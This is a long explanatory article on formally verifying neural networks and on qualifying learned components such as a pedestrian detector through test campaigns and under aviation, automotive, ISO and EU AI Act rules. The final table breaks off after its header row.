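Robustness is different from correctness, since a detector that never draws a box is perfectly robust but useless. A detector also shouldn't be robust to changes of every size, because if someone gradually fades a pedestrian out of an image, the right answer has to change at some point. But robustness can be defined exactly without referring to pedestrians. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) notes that it remains well defined where specifying the full task is often impractical or impossible, and researchers who verify neural networks have concentrated on it.

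## How far do proofs about neural networks reach?

Nobody can prove that a network recognises every pedestrian, because nobody can write that requirement as mathematics. Narrower requirements can be written exactly, and programs called neural network verifiers can prove that a network meets some of them for infinitely many inputs at once. Verifiers can do this for some networks with millions of parameters, but they often fail on others with fewer than 100,000.

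### Properties that people can write down

The most common property to prove is local robustness, which means that the network keeps its correct label for a given image as long as no pixel changes by more than ε, often one or two brightness levels out of 255. A proof covers every such change to that image, but engineers need a new proof for every new image.

Engineers can write more meaningful rules for a network whose inputs are physical quantities. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small networks to choose its turn advisories. Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles that describe its position and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn, and the system issues the advisory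 with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues set out ten properties for these networks in their 2017 paper on the verifier Reluplex. One is that the advice must not be "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The precondition is just a range for each of the five inputs.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the original checks took anywhere from seconds to days, and that some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers settled all 186 combinations of network and property with a limit of 116 seconds each. The property holds in 139 cases, and in the other 47, about a quarter, the verifiers found a situation in which the network violates it.

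Other properties compare two runs of the same network. Bollig mentions fairness, which might require that two loan applicants who differ only in a sensitive feature get the same decision. Until 2026, the competition's file format could not express a property that applies one network twice, but a new version can.

### One small network, three methods

A network with two inputs is small enough to verify by hand. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and let the network compute

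f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

where ReLU replaces a negative number with 0. Suppose the specification requires f ≤ 2.5.

The simplest method passes ranges through the network instead of numbers. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2. After ReLU, each lies between 0 and 2, so f is at most 4. This limit is correct but too high to prove the specification. To reach 4, both expressions would have to equal 2, which requires x₂ to be 0 and x₁ to be 2, and 2 is outside the range of x₁. The method does not rule this out because it treats the two expressions as independent.

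A better method replaces each ReLU with a straight line. Between y = −2 and y = 2, the graph of ReLU(y) is flat up to 0 and then rises to 2. The line y/2 + 1 joins the two ends of this graph and never falls below it, so ReLU(y) ≤ y/2 + 1. Therefore

f ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2.

The x₂ terms cancel, and x₁ is at most 1, so f is at most 3. Researchers call both methods bound propagation because they carry limits from layer to layer.

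A limit of 3 still doesn't prove that f ≤ 2.5. It doesn't disprove it either, because f may never reach 3, so the verifier has to return "unknown".

Branch and bound can prove more by splitting the problem into cases, much as a constraint solver does. ReLU(y) equals y if y is at least 0, and 0 otherwise, so once the verifier fixes the sign of y, it no longer needs to approximate ReLU with a line.

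- If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the first ReLU gives 0. The line for the other ReLU gives f ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, which is at most 2. This case is finished.
- If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the first ReLU gives x₁ + x₂, and f ≤ x₁ + x₂ + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. This can still be as large as 3, so the verifier splits again. If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, then f = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, then f = x₁ + x₂, which is also at most 2.

So f never exceeds 2. It equals 2 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, which makes 2 the exact maximum. The answers for three possible specifications are:

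| Specification | Ranges only (f ≤ 4) | Straight lines (f ≤ 3) | Branch and bound (f ≤ 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| f ≤ 3.5 | unknown | proved | proved |
| f ≤ 2.5 | unknown | unknown | proved |
| f ≤ 1.5 | unknown | unknown | false, with a counterexample |

Bound propagation is sound but incomplete. For ReLU networks, branch and bound is both sound and complete because the inputs to the ReLUs have finitely many combinations of signs, but a verifier with a time limit may still return "unknown".

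The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines these steps, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. It also needs a line below each ReLU. The slope of each line can be anything from 0 to 1, and the verifier adjusts these slopes to tighten the final limit. If that isn't enough, it splits the problem into cases and computes limits for thousands of them at once on a graphics processor (GPU).

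A ReLU whose input can't change sign within the precondition needs no splitting, which is one reason small values of ε are easier to verify. One network can therefore be harder to verify than another that computes the same function. Ladner and colleagues describe ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that more of its ReLUs have inputs that can change sign, which makes the same property harder to prove.

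### Why verification is NP-complete

Each ReLU whose input can be positive or negative may double the number of cases a proof has to cover. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which allow up to 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no method is likely to be fast on every such network.

The proof shows how to disguise a known hard problem as a question about a network. In the problem 3-SAT, a formula contains variables that are true or false and clauses such as "p or q or not r". The task is to find values that make every clause true. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and give each clause a neuron. For this clause, the neuron computes

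ReLU(r − p − q).

The result is 1 if r is true and both p and q are false, which is the only case where the clause is false. Otherwise the result is 0. The formula is therefore true exactly when all the clause neurons output 0.

The network's inputs can also be fractions, however. If every variable is 1/2, every clause neuron outputs 0, whatever the formula. The network needs a second output to rule this out. For each variable x between 0 and 1, it computes

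ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1).

This rises from 0 to 1/2 and then falls back to 0, so it is 0 only when x is 0 or 1.

If a verifier proves that no input makes all of these values 0, then the formula has no solution, and any counterexample it finds is a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no method can do that.

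The 2026 competition included 100 networks that encode 3-SAT formulas of up to 100 variables in a similar way. Their designer knew every answer in advance, so the networks can be used to check the verifiers. Four verifiers got all 100 right. As with constraint problems, many practical cases are much easier than the worst case.

### What verifiers can solve

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports seven ranked verifiers and 25 sets of instances, with networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. α,β-CROWN won, as it has every year since 2021.

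α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, against 12 others. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main part of the competition, or 94 percent, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108 solved. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that uses bound propagation without splitting, still solved 46 percent.

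| Networks | Parameters | Instances solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu turn advice | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

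These results contradict the common claim that neural networks cannot be verified. One set of instances used a much reduced version of the object detector YOLOv2. The task was to prove that small changes to a 52-by-52-pixel image never make the detector lose the object entirely. α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases.

The people who propose instances often remove the easy ones, so the percentages are not success rates for ordinary networks and images. The properties can also be very narrow. In one set, the network must keep its answer when a camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a fraction of a thousandth of a degree. An instance also counts as solved when a verifier finds a counterexample. All 36 solved instances for traffic signs were counterexamples, so no verifier proved any of those networks robust around any image.

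Networks also tend to need special training before robustness proofs succeed, and this training can reduce accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. One correctly labels 83.5 percent of unaltered test images. α,β-CROWN could prove that 66 percent stay correct when every pixel may change by up to two brightness levels. For a similar network and a change of up to eight levels, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 percent.

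### Answers that nobody can check

Eight of the 13 verifiers in 2026 gave answers that the organisers counted as wrong. Agate had 955, partly because a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58, and the other five had between 1 and 14, including α,β-CROWN with one. The count includes missing counterexamples, so not every error was a false proof.

False proofs are hard to count because the organisers usually don't know the right answer. If a verifier reports that a property holds, the organisers accept this unless another verifier produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, tests many inputs and reports that a property holds if the outputs are far enough from violating it. Its developer says such answers are unsound, but the organisers credited it with 204 of them.

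For the vision transformers in the table, a verifier called ACT reported that the property holds in all 200 instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN could settle, and it received full marks. But the designers of these instances had already removed almost every case in which they could find a counterexample, so if ACT's answers included false proofs, the other verifiers would have had little chance of exposing them.

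A user who relies on a proof about a neural network currently has to trust a large, fast-changing program that nobody has verified. Constraint solvers avoid this problem by producing certificates that a separate program can check. Some researchers have built similar certificates for neural networks, but the competition doesn't yet require them, and its organisers call requiring them a longer-term goal. α,β-CROWN made its one error on SoundnessBench, a set of instances that contains deliberately hidden counterexamples.

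### Larger networks and transformers

VGG-16 has almost 2,000 times as many parameters as the small vision transformers in the table, but α,β-CROWN solved all of the VGG-16 instances, so parameter count alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of those instances allow only one pixel to change, and the network's layers are of a type that verifiers handle well.

Verifying a larger network takes more memory, because bound propagation has to store the network's parameters together with large tables of coefficients. Standard programs keep all of this on one GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of dividing it between two GPUs. One method, which splits the calculations as well as the storage, cut peak memory roughly in half, from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per GPU. They measured this on a network with about a billion parameters but only one hidden layer.

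On deeper networks, the same method must use plain ranges for some layers, which makes the limits much looser. In a six-layer network, the limits were still correct, but they were off by more than 700 and too loose to prove much. The other method splits only the storage. It gives exactly the same limits as a single GPU and reduced peak memory by 34 to 39 percent. Memory is only part of the problem, though, since a second GPU does little about the number of cases to split.

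Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify because they use a mechanism called attention. A transformer processes text or images as a series of tokens. For each token, it gives every token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The network then uses these weights to combine the tokens in a weighted average. Changing one score changes all the weights, so a verifier can't handle the scores one at a time as it does with ReLUs.

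Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, solve one part of this problem exactly. Suppose a verifier knows a range for each score and wants the lowest possible weighted average of some fixed values, where the scores set the weights. They prove that the lowest average always occurs with each score at one end of its range, which leaves 2^16 = 65,536 combinations for 16 tokens. The best combination gives the smallest values their highest scores and the rest their lowest, so the verifier can sort the values and check only 17 combinations, one for each possible split point.

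This helped a lot on very small problems. For networks that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the share of correctly classified images with a robustness proof rose from 20 to 78 percent at ε = 0.03. For all ten digits and a smaller ε of 0.02, it rose only from 3 to 13 percent. In a separate test on artificial data, the method proved none of the 600 cases with 32 tokens, and none with 64 or 128.

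Language models are far beyond the reach of these proofs. The small vision transformers in the table have at most 76,000 parameters and three layers. Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, more than ten million times as many. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the main formal methods still apply only to small networks, although it expects proofs of individual properties to become feasible for models with billions of parameters. Agarwal and colleagues instead favour relating types of transformer to simpler mathematical machines to work out what the transformers can and cannot do.

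The competition's one set of instances about language works around the problem by verifying only a small classifier. One of its two networks detects whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine, so that a chatbot can answer truthfully. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. The verifiers settled every instance, but their proofs assume that the language model turns sentences with the same meaning into similar numbers.

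### Networks that control a machine

A network that steers a vehicle affects its own later inputs, so a verifier has to follow the network and the vehicle together over time to prove the system safe. ARCH-COMP is a yearly comparison of tools for this task. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 edition, which included four tools and 12 problems.

In one problem, similar to the braking car, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's acceleration. The car ahead suddenly slows down, and the network must keep a safe distance for the next five seconds. The safe distance is 10 metres plus the distance the car covers in 1.4 seconds. The car starts at between 30 and 30.2 metres per second, with the car ahead between 79 and 100 metres away.

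The network outputs a new acceleration every tenth of a second. A verifier starts with the set of all permitted positions and speeds. It uses bound propagation to find the range of accelerations the network could output. It then uses the equations of motion to find a region that contains every state the cars could reach a tenth of a second later. It repeats this 50 times. Each round adds some approximation error, so the region can grow until it includes a collision that could never happen, and the verifier then has to return "unknown".

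The network in this problem receives distances and speeds directly, so nobody has to define what a car looks like in pixels. The proof therefore depends on accurate sensors. It also covers only the stated starting conditions and five seconds of driving.

An invariant can remove the time limit. Suppose engineers train a second network to mark some states as safe. If a verifier proves that no marked state breaks a safety rule, and that the system always moves from a marked state to another marked state, then a system that starts in a marked state will stay safe for as long as it runs. VNN-COMP 2026 included 12 instances of this kind, with networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and states described by two to six numbers. α,β-CROWN proved six and found counterexamples for the other six. The proofs in both competitions also assume that the equations describe the real machine correctly.

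### Certificates that hold with stated confidence

Randomised smoothing gives a robustness guarantee for networks too large for bound propagation. Engineers build a new classifier from the original network rather than analysing the network itself. The new classifier makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on every noisy copy, and outputs the most common answer.

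The guarantee comes from the noise. Suppose each pixel's noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the network answers "pedestrian" for a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than one half. If someone alters the image slightly, the noisy copies of the new image largely overlap with those of the old one, so p can't fall far. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that after a change of size d, the share is still at least

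Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and d is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. This stays above one half as long as d is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p), so the most common answer remains "pedestrian".

Nobody can calculate p exactly, so engineers estimate it from a sample. If the network answers "pedestrian" for all 1,000 noisy copies in a sample, they can state with 99.9 percent confidence that p is at least 0.993, because a lower p would produce that result less than one time in a thousand. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.25, the guarantee then covers every change of size up to 0.62. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels, a change of that size could alter every pixel by about five brightness levels. If the network gives the same answer for all of 100,000 copies, the limit rises only to 0.95.

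Smoothing uses only the network's outputs, so it works for any type or size of network. This is consistent with the earlier result that a sound verifier with no access to the parameters may have to try almost every input, because smoothing accepts a small chance of error and its guarantee applies only to the new classifier, not to the original network. The new classifier is slow because it needs many runs for each image, and the noise can make it less accurate. *CertMoE* (2026) applies the idea to language models that send each token through only some of their parts.

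### Proofs based on understanding a model

Verifiers usually treat a network's parameters as numbers with no known purpose. If researchers work out what the parameters do, they can sometimes write a much shorter proof, as with the formula in Bollig's notes that computes the larger of two numbers.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues tried this on small transformers that pick the largest of a few numbers. They tested one of these models on every possible input and also worked out how it operates. Its attention gives most of the weight to the largest number, and the rest of the model copies that number to the output. A proof can therefore bound how much weight a smaller number could receive, and how much error this could cause, without checking every input.

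They compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs. The shorter proofs generally relied on more understanding of the model, and a more accurate explanation gave a better guarantee. The guarantee is a minimum accuracy over all inputs, so it allows some mistakes. The main obstacle was the small, irregular part of the parameters that no explanation covered. A proof must include the worst-case error for each piece of this part, and these errors add up.

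*Attention at Absolute Zero* goes further, proving that components that answer questions about family relationships make no mistakes. But both projects used exactly defined tasks and models small enough for people to understand completely. Nobody has yet produced such a proof for a whole language model.

### Rounding errors can void a proof

Most verifiers reason about exact arithmetic, but computers round. Consider a network that computes

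ReLU(x + 10^20) − 10^20

for x between 1 and 2. In exact arithmetic, the result is x, so a verifier can correctly prove that the output is at least 1. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, x is too small to change 10^20, and the output is 0.

Ordinary trained networks don't contain such numbers, but they can have the same problem. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard presented a way to find images that make a network give a wrong answer even though a complete verifier had reported it robust around them. Many researchers still accept this gap. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, for instance, note that their theorems hold for exact arithmetic, while most of their experiments used standard floating-point arithmetic. A verifier can allow for rounding by widening its bounds at every step, and the developers of PyRAT, which came third in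 2026, say it is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor.

Rounding also makes it harder to judge counterexamples. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted inputs slightly outside the permitted range. In the small network above, f is at most 2 when x₁ is at most 1. But if the organisers also accept x₁ = 1.0001, f can reach 2.0002, and a verifier could "refute" the true statement that f ≤ 2. Since 2026, a counterexample has had to meet the precondition exactly. If its output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the verifier still gets its points, but the result can't overturn another verifier's proof.

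Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise, because the program they use to check counterexamples also rounds. An engineer who needs f ≤ 2.5 can ask for a proof that f ≤ 2.4. The margin leaves room for ordinary rounding errors, but not for an error as large as the one in the network with 10^20.

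## How is a learned system qualified by a test campaign?

No verifier can prove that the pedestrian detector finds pedestrians, so a carmaker that wants to sell it has to run it and record the results. A test campaign is a planned series of trials with pass criteria fixed in advance. It ends with qualification, the decision whether the evidence justifies using the detector for a stated purpose.

### Domain and requirements

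The engineers first define the operational domain, the conditions in which the detector has to work. Suppose they choose town streets at up to 50 km/h, by day, at dusk and on lit streets at night, in dry weather, rain or light fog. Snow is outside this domain, so the car must recognise it and warn the driver that the automatic brake is off.

Developers have to translate the domain of the whole car into one for the detector, which depends on conditions such as glare and dirt on the lens. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) calls this translation a key remaining challenge for aircraft, where regulators set objectives but do not say which tools or methods will meet them.

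The engineers then turn the need for the car not to hit people into measurable requirements. At 50 km/h, a car covers 13.9 metres per second. If the brakes take half a second to respond and then slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, it needs about 7 + 14 = 21 metres to stop. On a wet road, where the brakes might slow it by only 4 metres per second every second, it needs about 31 metres. The detector therefore has to find people from further away in rain, when they are also harder to see.

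A requirement might then be that the detector misses no more than one pedestrian in 1,000 at 35 metres in rain. The engineers also have to define what counts as a miss. The camera takes 20 images per second, and one image without a box rarely matters, so they might count a miss only after six in a row. They also need a limit on false alarms, because a detector that drew boxes everywhere would miss nobody but would make the car brake constantly.

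Each combination of distance, light and weather needs its own limit, because a good average can hide a dangerous failure in rare conditions. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects requirements on several characteristics of a model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and whether the data cover all valid inputs.

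### Freezing the model and separating the data

Training produces many versions of a network, and a test result describes only one of them. Engineers therefore freeze a version and record its parameters, its data sets and the software that processed them. The US Department of Defense (2025) warns in its guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems that rapid changes to a system make it harder to generalise from any one test. The European regulator EASA does not currently accept models that continue to learn in use, and the FAA also plans to start with fixed models.

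Engineers usually change the frozen network once more before installing it in the vehicle. To fit it onto a small processor, they may round each parameter from 32 bits to 8. EASA asks applicants to list the properties that such a conversion must preserve and to check that it preserves them. Applicants must also repeat the performance tests on the converted network and explain any difference in the results.

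If the engineers tested the detector on its training images, they would partly be measuring how well it had memorised them. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) defines test data as separate from the training data and from the data engineers use to choose between versions. EASA says that the test set should share no data points with the other sets. Video needs a stricter split, because two images taken a twentieth of a second apart are different data points but almost the same picture. A careful team therefore assigns each drive, or even each town, to a single set.

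A test set also becomes less useful each time the team acts on its results. If the team retrains the detector to fix its failures and then tests it on the same images, they gradually fit it to those images. EASA warns that such retraining may invalidate the test set, in which case the team has to collect a new one.

The test data must also resemble what the car will meet. For simple quantities such as brightness or time of day, EASA suggests standard statistical tests that compare two distributions. These tests cannot cover everything in an image because, as EASA notes, nobody can list all possible backgrounds. EASA also describes a program that estimates how likely a data set is to come from the intended domain. Engineers can test this program without labels by checking that it gives a high probability for data from inside the domain and a low one for data from outside.

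### Deciding whether an output is right

A test oracle is whatever determines whether an output is right. For recorded images, it is usually a set of boxes people have drawn. Relabelling of the KITTI street scenes has shown that such boxes can contain many errors. A simulator avoids hand labelling because the program that draws the scene also records where each person stands.

Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen and colleagues introduced in 1998, needs no label. The tester only has to know a relation between the outputs for two related inputs. Let f be the detector and m the operation that mirrors an image, or a set of boxes, from left to right. Then for every image x,

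f(m(x)) = m(f(x)).

If the detector places a person between pixels 100 and 150 of an image 640 pixels wide, it should place her between pixels 490 and 540 of the mirrored image. If it doesn't, at least one of the two answers is wrong, though the test does not show which. A team can run this check on millions of unlabelled images.

Vanroose and colleagues tested constraint solvers in the same way, by adding redundant constraints and checking that the solutions did not change. In *DeepTest* (2018), Tian, Pei, Jana and Ray applied the idea to networks that steer a car. They added rain, fog or blur to road images and looked for large changes in the steering angle, since the road itself had not changed. They found thousands of errors.

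A metamorphic test, like a robustness proof, can't show that a detector is correct, so labelled tests are still needed. The metamorphic relation can also be wrong, for example if a tester adds so much artificial fog that nobody could see the pedestrian.

### Recorded, simulated and physical trials

Recorded images are easy to replay, but they don't change in response to the detector's output. If the detector finds a pedestrian late, the next image is still the one the original car's camera recorded. A replay can therefore measure the miss rate but can't show whether the car would have stopped.

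In scenario-based simulation, engineers describe a situation with adjustable quantities, such as a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van at a chosen distance and walking speed. The simulator draws the camera image, runs the detector and the brake, moves the car and draws the next image.

Suppose the pedestrian appears 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h on a dry road. Once the brakes engage, the car needs about 14 metres to stop. It covers the other 11 metres in 0.8 seconds, and the brakes take 0.5 seconds of that to respond. That leaves the detector 0.3 seconds to find her, hence the limit of six images. The engineers can run this scene thousands of times with different people, lighting and speeds without hurting anyone.

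The results are useful only if the simulated images are realistic enough. To check this, the team can stage some scenes with dummies on a test track and reproduce them in the simulator. If the detector finds the simulated dummy at 55 metres but the real one only at 40, the simulator makes the task too easy.

Track tests are slow and expensive, but they include the real camera, processor and brakes. EASA asks for the learned component to be tested first on the processor that will run it, and then connected to its sensors and the systems around it. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues also argue for analysing both the component and the whole system, because some risks arise only when the parts interact.

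### Searching for failures

Ordinary trials usually miss the rare conditions in which a detector fails, so engineers also look for failures deliberately. In adversarial search, they choose a score that measures how close the system came to failing, such as the smallest gap between the car and the pedestrian. An optimisation program then changes the scene to lower that score. If moving the sun closer to the horizon cuts the gap from four metres to two, the program tries moving the sun lower still.

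The same method works on individual pixels, where the program can use the network's parameters to calculate which changes will mislead it fastest. EASA suggests that formal tools can help with this search, since a solver looking for a counterexample does much the same thing as an attacker. EASA also asks for tests on inputs from outside the operational domain.

Engineers can't estimate a failure rate from the failures they find this way, because the search favors inputs that cause failures. They have to weight each input by the probability that it occurs in use. Bensalem and colleagues call the distribution of these probabilities the operational profile.

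Suppose 1 percent of pedestrians appear in strong glare and the rest in normal light, and the detector misses 10 percent of pedestrians in glare and 0.1 percent in normal light. Its miss rate in use is 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 10, or about 0.2 percent. A team that tested equal numbers of pedestrians in each condition and averaged the results would report about 5 percent. A team that left out glare would report 0.1 percent and not know how often the detector fails in the more dangerous condition.

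### Coverage measures

Testers of conventional software often measure coverage, such as the share of a program's statements that run in at least one test. Low coverage means that some of the code has never run, though a program with high coverage can still be incorrect. This measure is almost useless for a neural network, because nearly all of the network's calculations run on every input. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test can achieve 100 percent coverage.

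In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao, Yang and Jana proposed measuring tests by neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. They reasoned that a neuron that never becomes active may be responsible for untested behaviour. Their program altered images to activate more neurons and to make several networks trained for the same task disagree. When the networks disagreed, at least one had to be wrong, so the team didn't need labels. The program found thousands of errors, including cases where a network would have steered a car into a guard rail.

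Those errors show that the search worked, but not that neuron coverage was a good guide. Bollig's small network that approximates the larger of two numbers is a simple counterexample. The input (3, 2) gives all three of its neurons a positive output, so with a threshold of zero, this one test achieves full coverage without revealing that the network fails on some negative numbers.

Harel-Canada and colleagues examined the measure on image classifiers and steering networks in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They modified standard adversarial attacks to favour higher neuron coverage and compared the resulting test sets. Higher coverage led to fewer detected errors, less natural images and a stronger bias towards particular answers. Bensalem and colleagues attribute this to neurons having no clear meaning, unlike the variables in a program,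 so activating one more neuron doesn't necessarily test anything new.

EASA's guidance instead measures coverage of the requirements and of the operational domain. Among other things, it calls for performance results that cover all pairs of domain parameters. If the detector's domain has four parameters with three values each, there are 3⁴ = 81 combinations, but nine of them are enough to include every pair of values from any two parameters.

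| Light | Weather | Distance | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Dry | Near | Adult on foot |
| Day | Rain | Middle | Child |
| Day | Fog | Far | Wheelchair user |
| Dusk | Dry | Middle | Wheelchair user |
| Dusk | Rain | Far | Adult on foot |
| Dusk | Fog | Near | Child |
| Night | Dry | Far | Child |
| Night | Rain | Near | Wheelchair user |
| Night | Fog | Middle | Adult on foot |

There are 54 pairs of values, and each row contains six of them, so nine rows is the minimum. The table includes night with rain, night with a child, and rain with a child, but no row has all three, so a detector that fails only for children on rainy nights would pass. The engineers can add rows for combinations they consider dangerous, but they also have to think of the right parameters. If the table has no column for umbrellas, covering every pair does not show whether the detector works for people carrying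 them.

### Decision, retraining and use

After the trials, the team compares the results with the limits it set at the start. It sets them early because a team that has just measured 1.3 misses per 1,000 may find reasons to set the limit at 1.5. Each result also needs enough trials to be statistically reliable.

If the detector meets every limit except the one for fog at night, the engineers can retrain it or remove that condition from the operational domain. Removing it works only if the car can detect when it is in fog at night. If neither works, they should reject the detector.

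A retrained network needs a new test campaign even if its average performance has improved, because it may miss 20 pedestrians that the old version found while finding 50 that the old version missed. EASA sets out how much work an applicant must repeat after each kind of change. If an approved network moves to a new processor without retraining, the evidence about its training remains valid, but the applicant has to test the implementation again. A change of training software requires new verification of the network but no new data. If the network is given a new task, the applicant has to repeat all the work.

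Testing continues after release. ISO describes periodically repeating the original model tests as essential. For a frozen detector, this helps only if the images are new, because the same network will give the same answers on the old ones. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also lists other things to monitor, including changes in the input data, cyber threats, misuse and incidents. For example, a carmaker could collect scenes in which the driver braked hard but the detector had drawn no box.

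### What the rules require

Aviation has some of the most detailed guidance. EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02, from March 2024, contains most of the objectives described above. Aviation engineers grade components from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where it would have only minor effects, and EASA will initially accept learned components only at levels C and D. The proposed Issue 03, which EASA published for comment in June (EASA, 2026), adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation.

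EASA is also turning its guidance into regulation. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply them to each area of aviation. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as still moving towards such requirements.

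European and American standards bodies are jointly writing a standard for machine learning in aircraft, ED-324/ARP6983. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, but in December 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, due on 31 December. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the first edition will cover only levels C and D. They also report the FAA's concern that the draft concentrates on the development process rather than on evaluating the finished model.

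The FAA has meanwhile worked project by project. It agreed with Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, on the evidence needed for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice.

In 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which extends the existing car safety standards to errors and weaknesses in AI components. The manufacturer has to build an assurance argument that connects its evidence to the claim that the vehicle is safe enough. ELISA (2026), a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, lists ISO/PAS 8800 among the standards relevant to AI.

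The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers AI systems in general. Under Part 2, published in November 2025, testers start from the risks and choose tests that address them. The draft of Part 3 covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation. According to ISO's page for the draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), members voted on it in the summer of 2025, and ISO sent it back to the committee in October.

The EU's AI Act is legally binding. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires providers to test these systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand. Neither article sets a minimum accuracy.

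These duties do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own safety laws. The EU must take the duties into account when it writes new rules under those laws, as EASA is now doing. For other high-risk systems, the Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2026. While lawmakers were negotiating a delay to 2027 or 2028, the law firm A&O Shearman expected the later dates to remain in the final text but advised companies to keep planning for August 2026.

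### Where the rules accept proofs

DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the software standard DO-178C, lets applicants replace some of the tests required for conventional avionics software with formal analysis. The method must be sound, and the applicant must justify every assumption. Some tests on the real hardware remain compulsory because a proof about a program does not cover the processor that runs it. Airbus had already replaced some unit tests of A380 software with proofs, as Souyris and colleagues describe in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (2009).

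DO-333 relies on written requirements for the software, and the pedestrian detector has none for its main task. The rules for learned components therefore give proofs a smaller role. EASA considers formal methods promising as evidence of robustness, but notes they currently appear limited to local evaluations, which cover only the area around particular inputs.

EASA also expects methods of this kind to be needed to check that conversion has preserved a network's properties. Correct conversion is easier to specify than correct recognition, because the original network defines the right answer. Suppose a neuron multiplies 100 inputs, each between 0 and 1, by parameters between −1 and 1 and adds the results. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits changes each one by at most about 0.004, so it changes the sum by at most about 0.4 for any inputs in that range. A verifier can carry such limits through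 the remaining layers, although they may become too loose to be useful.

ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), is about proving the robustness of neural networks. It allows for three results: a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. ISO has also drafted a Part 3 on statistical methods.

| Document | Status | Role of proofs |
|---|---|---|
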